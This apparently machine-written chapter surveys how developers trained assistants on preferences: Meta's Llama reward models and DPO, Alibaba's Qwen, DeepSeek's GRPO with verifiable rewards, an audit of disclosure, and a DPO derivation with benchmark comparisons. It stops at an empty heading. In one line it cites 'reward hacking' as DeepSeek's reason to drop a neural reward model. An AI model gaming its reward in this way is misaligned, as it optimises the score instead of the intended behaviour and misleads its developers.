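Companies often release a language model with a technical report on how they built it, or a system card that focuses on its abilities and safety tests. Although outsiders can rarely check them, these reports and cards are good evidence of which methods a developer adopted, because a company has little reason to describe an expensive training stage it never ran. Their citations also show which earlier papers the team had read, or at least chose to credit.

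### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight models, in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT. Its report, *Llama 2* (2023), is one of the most detailed accounts a company has published of training an assistant on human preferences.

Meta began instruction tuning with public data from Google's FLAN work. It judged that much of the public data lacked the variety and quality needed to train a model for conversation, so it set aside millions of examples and paid vendors for new ones. It stopped after collecting 27,540 examples. In a check of 180 examples, the tuned model's answers were often as good as those written by people, and Meta decided to put more of its annotation effort into comparisons of model answers.

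For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read replies from two versions of the model, chose one, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Like Anthropic, Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, with different instructions. In the safety data, both replies were safe in 47 percent of cases, both were unsafe in 35 percent, and only the preferred reply was safe in 18 percent. Meta excluded cases in which the annotator preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one.

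Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had published. While the first batches were coming in, it trained its reward models on about 1.5 million public comparisons, including 166,000 from Anthropic and 177,000 from OpenAI's work on summaries. Meta kept the public data in the final mixture because it did no visible harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit. The training data for the final safety reward model included all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so the judgments of Anthropic's crowdworkers helped shape what Meta's assistant would refuse.

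The strength ratings changed the reward model's loss, which became

− log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

where the margin m is larger when the annotator expressed a stronger preference. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen reply 1 point above the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, it is 0.69, the same as if the model had scored the replies equally with no margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta found that the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on clear-cut pairs. That model agreed with annotators on 81 percent of the pairs they had rated "significantly better" and on only 55 percent of those they could barely separate.

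Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model had trouble with the conflict between helping and refusing. It used the safety score when a prompt looked risky or that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta's fixed rule usually put safety first, whereas OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training.

Meta then trained five successive versions of the assistant. The early ones used only *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes on that reply as if it were a demonstration. Meta added PPO near the end. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated replies for rejection sampling, and the smaller models trained on the ones selected. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, which Meta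 fixed by training on the best replies from all earlier versions instead of only the latest.

Annotators judged new replies every week, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the assistant's writing becomes less like the text the reward model was trained on. Christiano and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2017.

In Meta's own test on about 4,000 prompts, none involving coding or reasoning, raters preferred the largest Llama 2 assistant to ChatGPT 36 percent of the time and called a tie 31.5 percent of the time. So a company with a strong base model, published papers to draw on and a large annotation budget had roughly caught up with ChatGPT on ordinary conversation.

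### Alibaba's first Qwen assistant

Two months later, Alibaba published the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which describes how it combined methods from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba trained a reward model and ran PPO, citing Christiano and colleagues and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. Following Anthropic, it trained the reward model first on a large, rough set of comparisons and then on a smaller, better set. It also used a chat template in the style of OpenAI's and, as OpenAI had done, mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning to limit the alignment tax.

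Alibaba worked out other details itself. It built a system of about 6,600 tags to keep its prompts varied. Before each PPO run, it trained the value function alone for 50 steps to let it adjust to the reward model. It set the divergence penalty's weight at 0.04, while Meta had used 0.01 or 0.005. When annotators in China ranked replies to 300 Chinese instructions, the version trained with RLHF clearly beat those trained only on demonstrations.

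Alibaba also tested its reward model on other organisations' preference data. The finished model agreed with 75 percent of the choices in one of Alibaba's own datasets and 74 percent in one of Anthropic's, though the first round of training had included a large amount of comparison data from sources the company did not list. The similar figures suggest that the two groups of annotators broadly agreed about what makes a reply helpful. They don't show whether the groups would have agreed about politics or about when a model should refuse a request.

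### The recipe of 2024

By mid-2024, both Meta and Alibaba had stopped relying on PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of rejection sampling, instruction tuning and DPO, which trains directly on comparisons without reinforcement learning. Meta had also tried PPO-style algorithms, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and gave better results, especially on a test of following precise instructions.

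Meta still trained a reward model, mainly to choose the best of 10 to 30 candidate replies for instruction tuning. It dropped the margin because the benefit shrank as the data grew. It now used strength of preference to choose which comparisons to keep, discarding pairs that annotators had rated as close. Meta also began asking annotators to improve the winning reply by editing it or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked replies, with the edited one first.

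People wrote much less of the instruction-tuning data than before. Meta states that "most of our training data is model-generated", and it used over 2.7 million synthetic examples for programming alone. Training on a bigger model's output improved the smaller models, but training the largest model on its own output did not help and could make it worse. Meta solved this by having the model write a solution and tests for it, running the code, and having the model revise the solution when a test failed. Meta kept only dialogues that passed every check. About 20 percent of solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

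The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar approach at Alibaba. After instruction tuning on more than 500,000 examples, the company ran DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. It then ran DPO "online", where the current model wrote several replies and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a new comparison. This keeps the data close to the model's current behaviour without a person judging each new pair, but any errors in the reward model carry over into the comparisons.

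In a 2024 post in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert saw a new standard recipe in reports from Meta, Nvidia and Apple, in which models wrote most demonstrations, people mainly supplied preferences, and developers repeated the training cycle several times and filtered the data heavily. Meta ran six rounds of preference training for Llama 3.1. Nvidia ran two rounds of instruction tuning and then four of preference training for Nemotron-4 340B, and replaced much of the human preference data with synthetic data. Lambert considered Nvidia's model a weaker assistant, so the cheaper version of the recipe may have lowered quality.

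Developers also wanted AI feedback for reasons other than cost. In *Decoding Alignment*, a review of documents from several large developers, Chalkidis (2025) notes that OpenAI added synthetic comparisons to GPT-4's reward-model data to reduce invented facts. Anthropic continued to cite its constitution in its reports on Claude 2 and Claude 3.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

DeepSeek made a different change. PPO's value function is usually about as large as the model in training, which makes it expensive to run. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek replaced it with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the model answers the same question several times. Each reply's advantage is

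advantage = ( reply's reward − group's average reward ) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to an algebra problem and two are correct. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. GRPO assigns each answer's advantage to every token in that answer, then raises or lowers the tokens' probabilities with the same clipping as PPO.

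On an easier problem with six correct answers out of eight, the advantage would be +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the largest effect. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several later methods that pick problems of intermediate difficulty during training, because the model has the most to learn from them.

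For the first version of GRPO, DeepSeek used about 144,000 mathematics questions and generated 64 answers to each question it trained on. The rewards came from a reward model trained on checks of whether answers were right. GRPO can work with any kind of reward, so a developer can adopt it without adopting verifiable rewards.

DeepSeek dropped the reward model for R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model it described in January 2025. It applied GRPO directly to a base model, using simple rules to check whether the answer was correct and in the right format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how the project developed, quotes DeepSeek's reason: a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking", another name for over-optimization, in large-scale training. DeepSeek also reported two approaches that it had tried early on and abandoned.

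Meta and DeepSeek both used automatic checks to correct for the weaknesses of model-written data and model-given scores. Meta used the checks to choose examples for instruction tuning, while DeepSeek used the results as the reward. Unlike a reward model trained on comparisons, a test of computer code doesn't reflect the preferences of a group of raters. However, someone still has to decide what to test, and such tests can't judge writing such as a condolence letter.

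### What preference training still does

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer pipeline:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Run reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. Collect good replies by rejection sampling, add examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tune again.
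4. Run reinforcement learning a second time to make the model more helpful and harmless.

DeepSeek's R1 is the project best known for verifiable rewards, but its later training also used human preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, the first round of reinforcement learning used only rules, and the second added preference-based reward models once the reasoning skills were established. DeepSeek also accepted a small loss in performance from the language reward because people found the results easier to read.

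This division of labour fits Lambert's description of preference training as mainly about style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure. Some later developers left out preference training because of their models' intended use. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Software could check the answer to every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning data, so the team used a form of GRPO with verifiable rewards and avoided the noise of a reward model. A year earlier, the French company Mistral had limited the training of its reasoning model, Magistral, to problems with checkable answers.

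For general assistants, 2026 reports still include a stage for open-ended quality, but it uses far less new human judgment. *Rufus-Air* (2026) presents an open recipe with a stage called RLHF that uses no new human labels. A downloadable reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, scores replies to prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. The team kept complex instructions out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a reply met every condition.

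For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it replaced single-score reward models with the language model itself, which judged replies against written criteria. Reinforcement learning trained the model to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this needed only a small and varied set of human annotations. The approach resembles Anthropic's constitutional method in that people spend more effort writing standards and less comparing replies, though DeepSeek's report gives no evidence that the idea came from Anthropic.

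DeepSeek-V4's training also has a new final stage, *on-policy distillation*, which replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's previous pipeline. DeepSeek first used GRPO to train more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming. A single student model then generated its own replies, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. Nvidia was working on a similar method. The bibliography of the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) includes an Nvidia paper, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, with multi-domain on-policy distillation in its title.

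### Reported methods by developer

The table lists what developers reported. The dates are those of the report or release.

| Developer | Model and date | Reported post-training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT, March 2022 | Demonstrations, reward model, PPO | Ouyang and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | Reward model trained on human and some synthetic comparisons | Chalkidis |
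| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | Training against flattery and for safety policies; use of human comparisons not stated | Chalkidis |
| Anthropic | Research assistants, 2022 | RLHF, then AI feedback | Chalkidis |
| Anthropic | Claude 4, May 2025 | Workers select preferred replies; few details of their use | Chalkidis |
| Google | Gemini 1, December 2023 | Human ratings and reward models | Chalkidis |
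| Google | Gemma 1, February 2024 | Human comparisons and a Bradley-Terry reward model | Chalkidis |
| Meta | Llama 2, July 2023 | Two reward models, rejection sampling, PPO | *Llama 2* |
| Meta | Llama 3, July 2024 | Reward model, rejection sampling, DPO | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Alibaba | Qwen, September 2023 | Reward model, PPO | *Qwen Technical Report* |
| Alibaba | Qwen2, July 2024 | Offline DPO, then online DPO | *Qwen2 Technical Report* |
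| DeepSeek | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | GRPO with a reward model | *DeepSeekMath* |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | GRPO with verifiable rewards, then preference rewards as well | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek | V4, 2026 | GRPO, a language model as judge, on-policy distillation | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Mistral | Mixtral Instruct, 2024 | DPO on paired feedback | Chalkidis |
| Mistral | Magistral, 2025 | Verifiable problems only | Chalkidis |
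| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | Instruction tuning, then a DPO variant weighted by reward | Interconnects |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-Cascade 2, 2026 | Reinforcement learning in stages, on-policy distillation | *KMed-31B Technical Report* |
| Ai2 (Allen Institute for AI) | Tülu 3, November 2024 | Instruction tuning, DPO, verifiable rewards | Lambert |

Every developer in the table reports some kind of preference training, though not for every model. The algorithms changed much faster than the basic approach of learning from comparisons. Meta and Alibaba each switched from PPO to DPO in about a year.

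### An audit of six model families

Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, audited the public documents for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The audit put ten questions to each family's documents:

1. What objectives should the models meet?
2. Who chose the objectives?
3. Which objective takes priority when they conflict?
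4. What do annotators do: compare replies, edit them or label them?
5. How does the developer hire, select and train annotators?
6. How does it select prompts?
7. Does it filter the preference data?
8. How much preference data does it collect?
9. How does it use the data in training?
10. Does it publish the data?

Chalkidis graded each answer from 0, for no information, to 4, for a complete answer that meets the standards of open science. All six families pursued helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, the three aims Anthropic's researchers had proposed in a 2021 paper. Chalkidis therefore calls that paper an undeclared authority for the whole field.

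The similarity is weaker evidence of copying than it appears, because almost any company selling an assistant would want it to be useful, safe and accurate. Chalkidis also sometimes had to translate a company's own terms into the three aims, such as Google's creativity, factuality and safety. Alibaba's Qwen2 report is stronger evidence, since it uses Anthropic's three adjectives, "helpful, honest, and harmless". But Alibaba later gave its annotators six criteria, including conciseness and relevance.

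Developers rarely explained who had chosen the aims or how to rank them. Only Anthropic had published preference data from any of the six families, releasing about 160,000 comparisons. OpenAI had released comparisons from earlier projects, but none from the GPT assistants.

Developers' reports became less detailed over time. Chalkidis found high-quality information only for early GPT, Claude and Llama models. Meta, for example, gave the exact number of comparisons for Llama 2 but only percentages for Llama 3: 82 percent general English, 7 percent coding, 6 percent reasoning and tools, and 5 percent multilingual. The Llama 4 model card mentions only a combination of human data from vendors and synthetic data.

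Chalkidis offers three explanations besides commercial secrecy. Companies had turned their attention to reasoning and to images and other media, they may have had little new to report about human feedback, and they were using more AI feedback. The audit can't separate these causes. It left out DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Ai2's OLMo, so it doesn't show that the whole industry became more secretive. DeepSeek's 2026 report explains its distillation method in detail, including the formula, but doesn't give the number of human annotations or describe the people who made them. Developers still publish details of their algorithms, but they now give little information about whose judgments shaped their models.

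The developers' original reports contradict Chalkidis's audit in several places. Chalkidis excluded the first Qwen report, saying it "does not involve alignment from human feedback", but that report has a section on RLHF with human annotators. Leaving it out hides Alibaba's move from PPO to DPO. Chalkidis also found no information on how Meta used its preference data after Llama 2, although the Llama 3 report explains this at length. That mistake makes the decline in disclosure look steeper than it was.

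OpenAI's customers supplied only the prompts, and contractors ranked the replies. This answers another question in the audit, where Chalkidis wondered how customers could have supplied comparisons without any training.

Some of the audit's dates are also wrong. It places Qwen2.5 (January 2024) before Qwen2 (September 2024), although Alibaba had published its Qwen2 report in July. It dates GPT-4 to November 2023 and GPT-4.5 to May 2024, but OpenAI released them in March 2023 and February 2025. The original reports are therefore a safer source for working out who adopted a method first. The errors don't affect the audit's findings about unpublished data and missing details on annotators, and Chalkidis presents it as a working paper open to correction.

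### Contractors who work for several developers

Annotation companies could pass know-how between developers even when nothing was published. For its 2022 assistant, Anthropic used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and later Upwork, where its competitor OpenAI had also found contractors for InstructGPT.

OpenAI and Anthropic used the same marketplace but may not have gotten similar judgments from it, because clients can choose different workers and give them different instructions. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic used only workers in the United States, picked the most prolific and did not filter them by agreement.

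Meta found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance. When a vendor takes on a new client, it might bring experienced workers, software for multi-turn comparisons, or a better idea of how to write instructions. Old comparisons may be less useful. According to Interconnects, Lambert's team at Hugging Face bought a small set of preference data and failed to make comparisons gathered for one model work for another.

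Lambert estimated from the Llama 2 figures and industry rumours that Meta had probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data. Sums this large give vendors a strong reason to improve. Vendors delivered such data in batches, which helps explain why companies trained in rounds. Several developers may have settled on similar schedules partly because they bought from the same kind of supplier.

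These are reasons to expect practices to spread through contractors, but the developers' reports contain no direct evidence of it, such as an account of a vendor bringing a practice from one client to another. Recent reports seldom name vendors, which makes the question harder to study. Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4, for example, mention several data work platforms without naming them. Journalists have described a worldwide annotation industry, much of it in poorer countries, and Chalkidis found that the companies' documents do not acknowledge it.

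### How far the reports can be trusted

Companies choose what to report, and they have more reason to describe a method that worked than one they skipped. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT's release many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase. Few companies that skipped RLHF would have published a report to say so, so a count of published reports is likely to overstate how quickly and widely preference training spread.

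The stated reasons for a choice may also be incomplete. Meta reported that it switched to DPO because it required less compute and gave better results. A member of the Llama 3 team, quoted in Interconnects, added that the simple procedure let people working on coding, mathematics and other areas feed their data into one shared loop. This benefit concerns the management of a large team, so testing the algorithms alone would not reveal it.

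Developers also use terms inconsistently. Alibaba used "RLHF" for PPO with a reward model in 2023 and for two stages of DPO in 2024. *Rufus-Air* uses it for a stage in which no person judges any new reply. A search for "RLHF" would count all three as the same method. It would also miss similar methods with different names, such as Apple's iTeC, a way of selecting replies that Lambert found very similar to Meta's rejection sampling.

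## Direct preference optimization: the derivation and the comparison tests

By 2024, Meta and Alibaba had both replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which a group at Stanford University had published only the year before. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF has a best possible result that can be written as a formula. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged that formula to turn preference training into ordinary supervised training on comparisons. Anyone who could already do instruction tuning had most of the software for DPO.

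### The derivation

DPO has the same objective as the last stage of RLHF: a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Take a single prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to a reply y, π(y) the probability under the new model, and r(y) the reward. Training should maximise the average, over replies that the new model generates, of

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

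where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model, π*, multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) over all possible replies. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Solving this formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective shows that no other model does better than π*. The objective becomes β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term does not depend on the new model π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

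Researchers knew this formula before 2023, but it was hard to use because Z covers every reply the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible replies of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid calculating Z. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and it cancels:

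P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( β log( π*(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β log( π*(B) / π_ref(B) ) )

The reward no longer appears. The formula now predicts raters' choices from the probabilities that two language models give to the replies, which a developer can calculate directly. Training adjusts the new model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible, by minimising

loss = − log sigmoid( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

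This is the loss for training a reward model, with β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) in place of the score. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this substitution. Training is now a classification task, predicting which of two replies the rater chose.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, A and B, which the starting model writes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A has a reward of 0, B has a reward of 1, and β is 1. Multiplying each starting probability by the exponential of the reward gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 2.718, or about 1.087, for B. Their sum, about 1.687, is Z. The best model therefore writes A with probability 0.6 / 1.687, or about 0.36, and B with probability 0.64.

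The penalty keeps the best model from always writing B. The objective is 0.52 for the best model and 0.40 for the unchanged starting model. It is only 0.08 for a model that always writes B, because the penalty for so large a change is 0.92, almost as much as the reward.

The probabilities alone are enough to recover the gap between the rewards. For B, log(0.6444 / 0.4) is about 0.477. For A, log(0.3556 / 0.6) is about −0.523. The difference is 1, which is the gap between the rewards.

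With DPO, the model has to learn these probabilities from comparisons. At the start, the new model is a copy of the starting model, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is then −log sigmoid(0) = log 2, or about 0.693, for every comparison. A reward gap of 1 means raters choose B about 73 percent of the time. Once the model reaches 0.36 and 0.64, the loss is 0.31 for comparisons where raters chose B and 1.31 for those where they chose A, which averages 0.58. No other pair of probabilities gives a lower average on such data.

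During training, comparisons that the model gets wrong count for more. The weight of each comparison is the probability that the model currently assigns to the opposite choice. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 when the model's reward for the right reply is 1 higher than for the wrong one, and 0.73 when it is 1 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

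### What DPO removes and what it still needs

A developer who uses DPO instead of PPO no longer has to

- train a separate reward model,
- train a value function alongside the language model,
- generate replies during training, which is slow, or
- write and tune reinforcement learning code.

DPO training involves two networks, the model in training and a frozen copy of its starting point, instead of four, which saves computing and engineering. The developer still needs an instruction-tuned model, a set of judgments comparing replies, and a sensible choice of β and learning rate.

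The starting model should also write text similar to the replies in the comparisons. If the model that wrote those replies isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred replies. Many later disputes about DPO concern what happens when the starting model's text differs from the replies in the comparisons.

### The first tests

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, using material that others had released: OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies, EleutherAI's GPT-J model, and open-source code for PPO. This is an example of what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, since earlier releases let a university group work on a method that needed less compute without hiring raters to produce training data.

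GPT-4 judged the summaries and preferred DPO's to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26 percent.

In a simpler test, models learned to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at any given divergence from the starting model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so this difference came from how well each one optimized it.

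The dialogue test gave much weaker evidence about what a well-run PPO project could achieve. The team tried a publicly available model trained with PPO, but couldn't get it to beat an untuned base model. Instead, it compared DPO with a method that generates 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better.

### Comparisons with better-tuned PPO

A year later, two groups put more effort into PPO and reached a different result. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on five sets of comparisons, once with DPO and once with PPO, and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and safety. The average was 56.8 before preference training.

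| Comparisons | Source of the judgments | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes by web users | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. It did better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). Both methods used the same labelled data, though PPO also generated new replies during training. One sentence in the paper says DPO did better in a further test on Llama 3, but in the results table DPO scored 64.1 and PPO scored 64.9, or 65.8 with a larger reward model.

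The choice of data had a larger effect. Among four datasets with 60,908 comparisons each, switching from the worst to the best raised the DPO score by 4.3 points and the PPO score by 4.9. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets of different sizes, the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Chatbot Arena data produced the lowest average, mostly because it made the model much less safe.

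Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found larger differences. They were puzzled that DPO models led many academic benchmarks while ChatGPT and Claude came from the older approach with a reward model. In their test with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies 42 percent of the time and DPO's 30 percent, with 28 percent ties.

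The gap was widest in competitive programming, with a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. On the CodeContests benchmark, PPO raised the share of solved problems from 15.2 to 22.4 percent, while DPO reduced it to zero. The DPO model had begun to write meaningless code, so the result is better evidence that training can collapse than of how much the methods usually differ. In addition, PPO's reward came from running the programs, not from anyone's preferences.

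PPO also did badly at first. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, Xu and colleagues' basic version of PPO reduced the success rate from 38.6 to 18.0 percent. The rate rose to 44.4 percent after they rescaled the advantages in each batch, enlarged the batches, and slowly updated the reference model to follow the model being trained. A developer who didn't know these settings could easily have concluded that PPO makes models worse.

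The comparisons disagree partly because DPO beat PPO when researchers used ordinary PPO settings but lost when they tuned PPO carefully. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google gave each of 17 algorithms the same limited budget for trying settings, in over 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. DPO was among the best and PPO was not. The result is weak evidence about training on fixed data, because the study's version of DPO collected new comparisons during training. Its judge, a larger Gemma model, was also right only about 70 percent of the time.

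### How much depends on the data

Later work supports Ivison and colleagues' finding that data matters a great deal. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained models on five open datasets with the same DPO settings. An instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 50.1 over 14 benchmarks before this training and between 50.2 and 54.0 after it, depending on the dataset. A Qwen model rose from 56.6 to between 57.0 and 59.6. A dataset of only code comparisons raised Llama's score on one programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on a test of science questions from 55.0 to 45.1.

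Djuhera and colleagues also checked the comparisons with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, it gave the chosen reply the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Some disagreement is reasonable when two replies are almost equally good, and the reward model makes mistakes too. But after removing weak and redundant examples, they built a mixture that was 30 percent smaller than the best original dataset and did better on key benchmarks.

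Researchers differ on which feature of the data matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen replies matters most and that the rejected ones matter much less. Ivison and colleagues concluded that choosing well between replies matters more than having a better model write them. The two findings are compatible, since better choices also raise the quality of the chosen replies.

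Some summaries exaggerate how cleanly one can separate the effects of data and algorithm. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, compares an 8 percent improvement from better data with a 2.5 percent improvement from using PPO instead of DPO. Both numbers come from Ivison and colleagues, but the first is the largest gain over a model with no preference training, in instruction following and truthfulness, while the second is PPO's largest advantage over DPO, in mathematics. On equal-sized datasets, which allow a fairer comparison, the choice of data changed scores by four to five points and the choice of algorithm by at most 1.2.

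### The problem with fixed data

Standard DPO trains on replies that someone collected in advance, and its loss depends only on those replies. Xu and colleagues show why this is dangerous, using an example with three possible replies. The starting model writes A half the time, B half the time, and never C. The data contains one comparison, in which A beat B. The loss falls to its minimum when the model stops writing B, whatever it writes instead. A model that writes A 10 percent of the time and C 90 percent of the time therefore fits the data perfectly, even though no one has judged C.

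PPO would avoid this outcome because it generates replies during training and applies the divergence penalty to them. The starting model never writes C, so the penalty for writing it would be infinite. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that any solution PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO would never reach some of the solutions that minimise this loss.

Real language models give every reply at least a tiny probability, and training normally stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so the example exaggerates the problem. Still, in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight replies, DPO raised the probability of one reply from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that reply was not in the data.

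The same weakness appeared in a test on real safety data. Xu and colleagues took a Llama 2 model tuned on Alpaca, a public set of demonstrations, and trained it on comparisons between replies unlike its own. Before this training, 42 percent of the model's replies were safe. PPO raised this to 99.5 percent, but DPO only to 55 percent. Fine-tuning on safe replies from the new dataset before DPO raised the figure to 72 percent. Removing pairs in which both replies were unsafe raised it to 81 percent, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 96 percent but made the model less helpful.

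Developers who download public comparisons often train their model on replies that another model wrote. Shared data makes DPO inexpensive to try, but the mismatch between those replies and the model's own may limit how well it works.

### Online and iterative DPO

The usual remedy, which Alibaba used for Qwen2, is to make new comparisons from the current model's own replies, ranked by a reward model or an automatic check. Iterative DPO does this in rounds, and online DPO does it at every training step.

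On Xu and colleagues' safety data, two rounds of iterative DPO raised the model's safety rate to 99.7 percent, about the same as PPO's, but its replies were much less helpful than PPO's. In programming, the model trained with iterative DPO still did worse than the model it started from.

Researchers at Meta had more success. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that generated the replies. They compared DPO with GRPO, the form of PPO without a value function. One set of runs used mathematics problems with checkable answers, and another used ordinary chatbot requests, where a downloaded reward model scored the replies. Math500 measures the share of correct answers, and the other two tests use GPT-4o to judge replies to open-ended requests.

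| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, all replies from the starting model | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, model for replies updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, model for replies updated every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The first kind of DPO also used the model's own replies, but the model had changed since generating them. Keeping the replies up to date removed most of the gap between DPO and GRPO. In mathematics, updating only every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step, with a score of 58.9. On chatbot requests, updating every 100 steps made training too unstable. Longer intervals save time because many processors can generate replies in parallel without waiting for the latest version of the model.

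Lanchantin and colleagues used a single starting model and reported that DPO runs often went wrong suddenly until they adjusted the optimiser. The reward model gave higher scores to long replies, which may have inflated some chat scores, although AlpacaEval corrects for length. In one run, training only on chat requests cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. The gap between GRPO and DPO updated every step was much smaller, at under 4 points on all three tests.

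Online DPO needs a way to score new replies and a system for generating them, both of which the original method removed, but it still needs no value function. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection of comparisons in online DPO and found little advantage over choosing them at random, so an elaborate selection method seems unnecessary.

### Changing the formula

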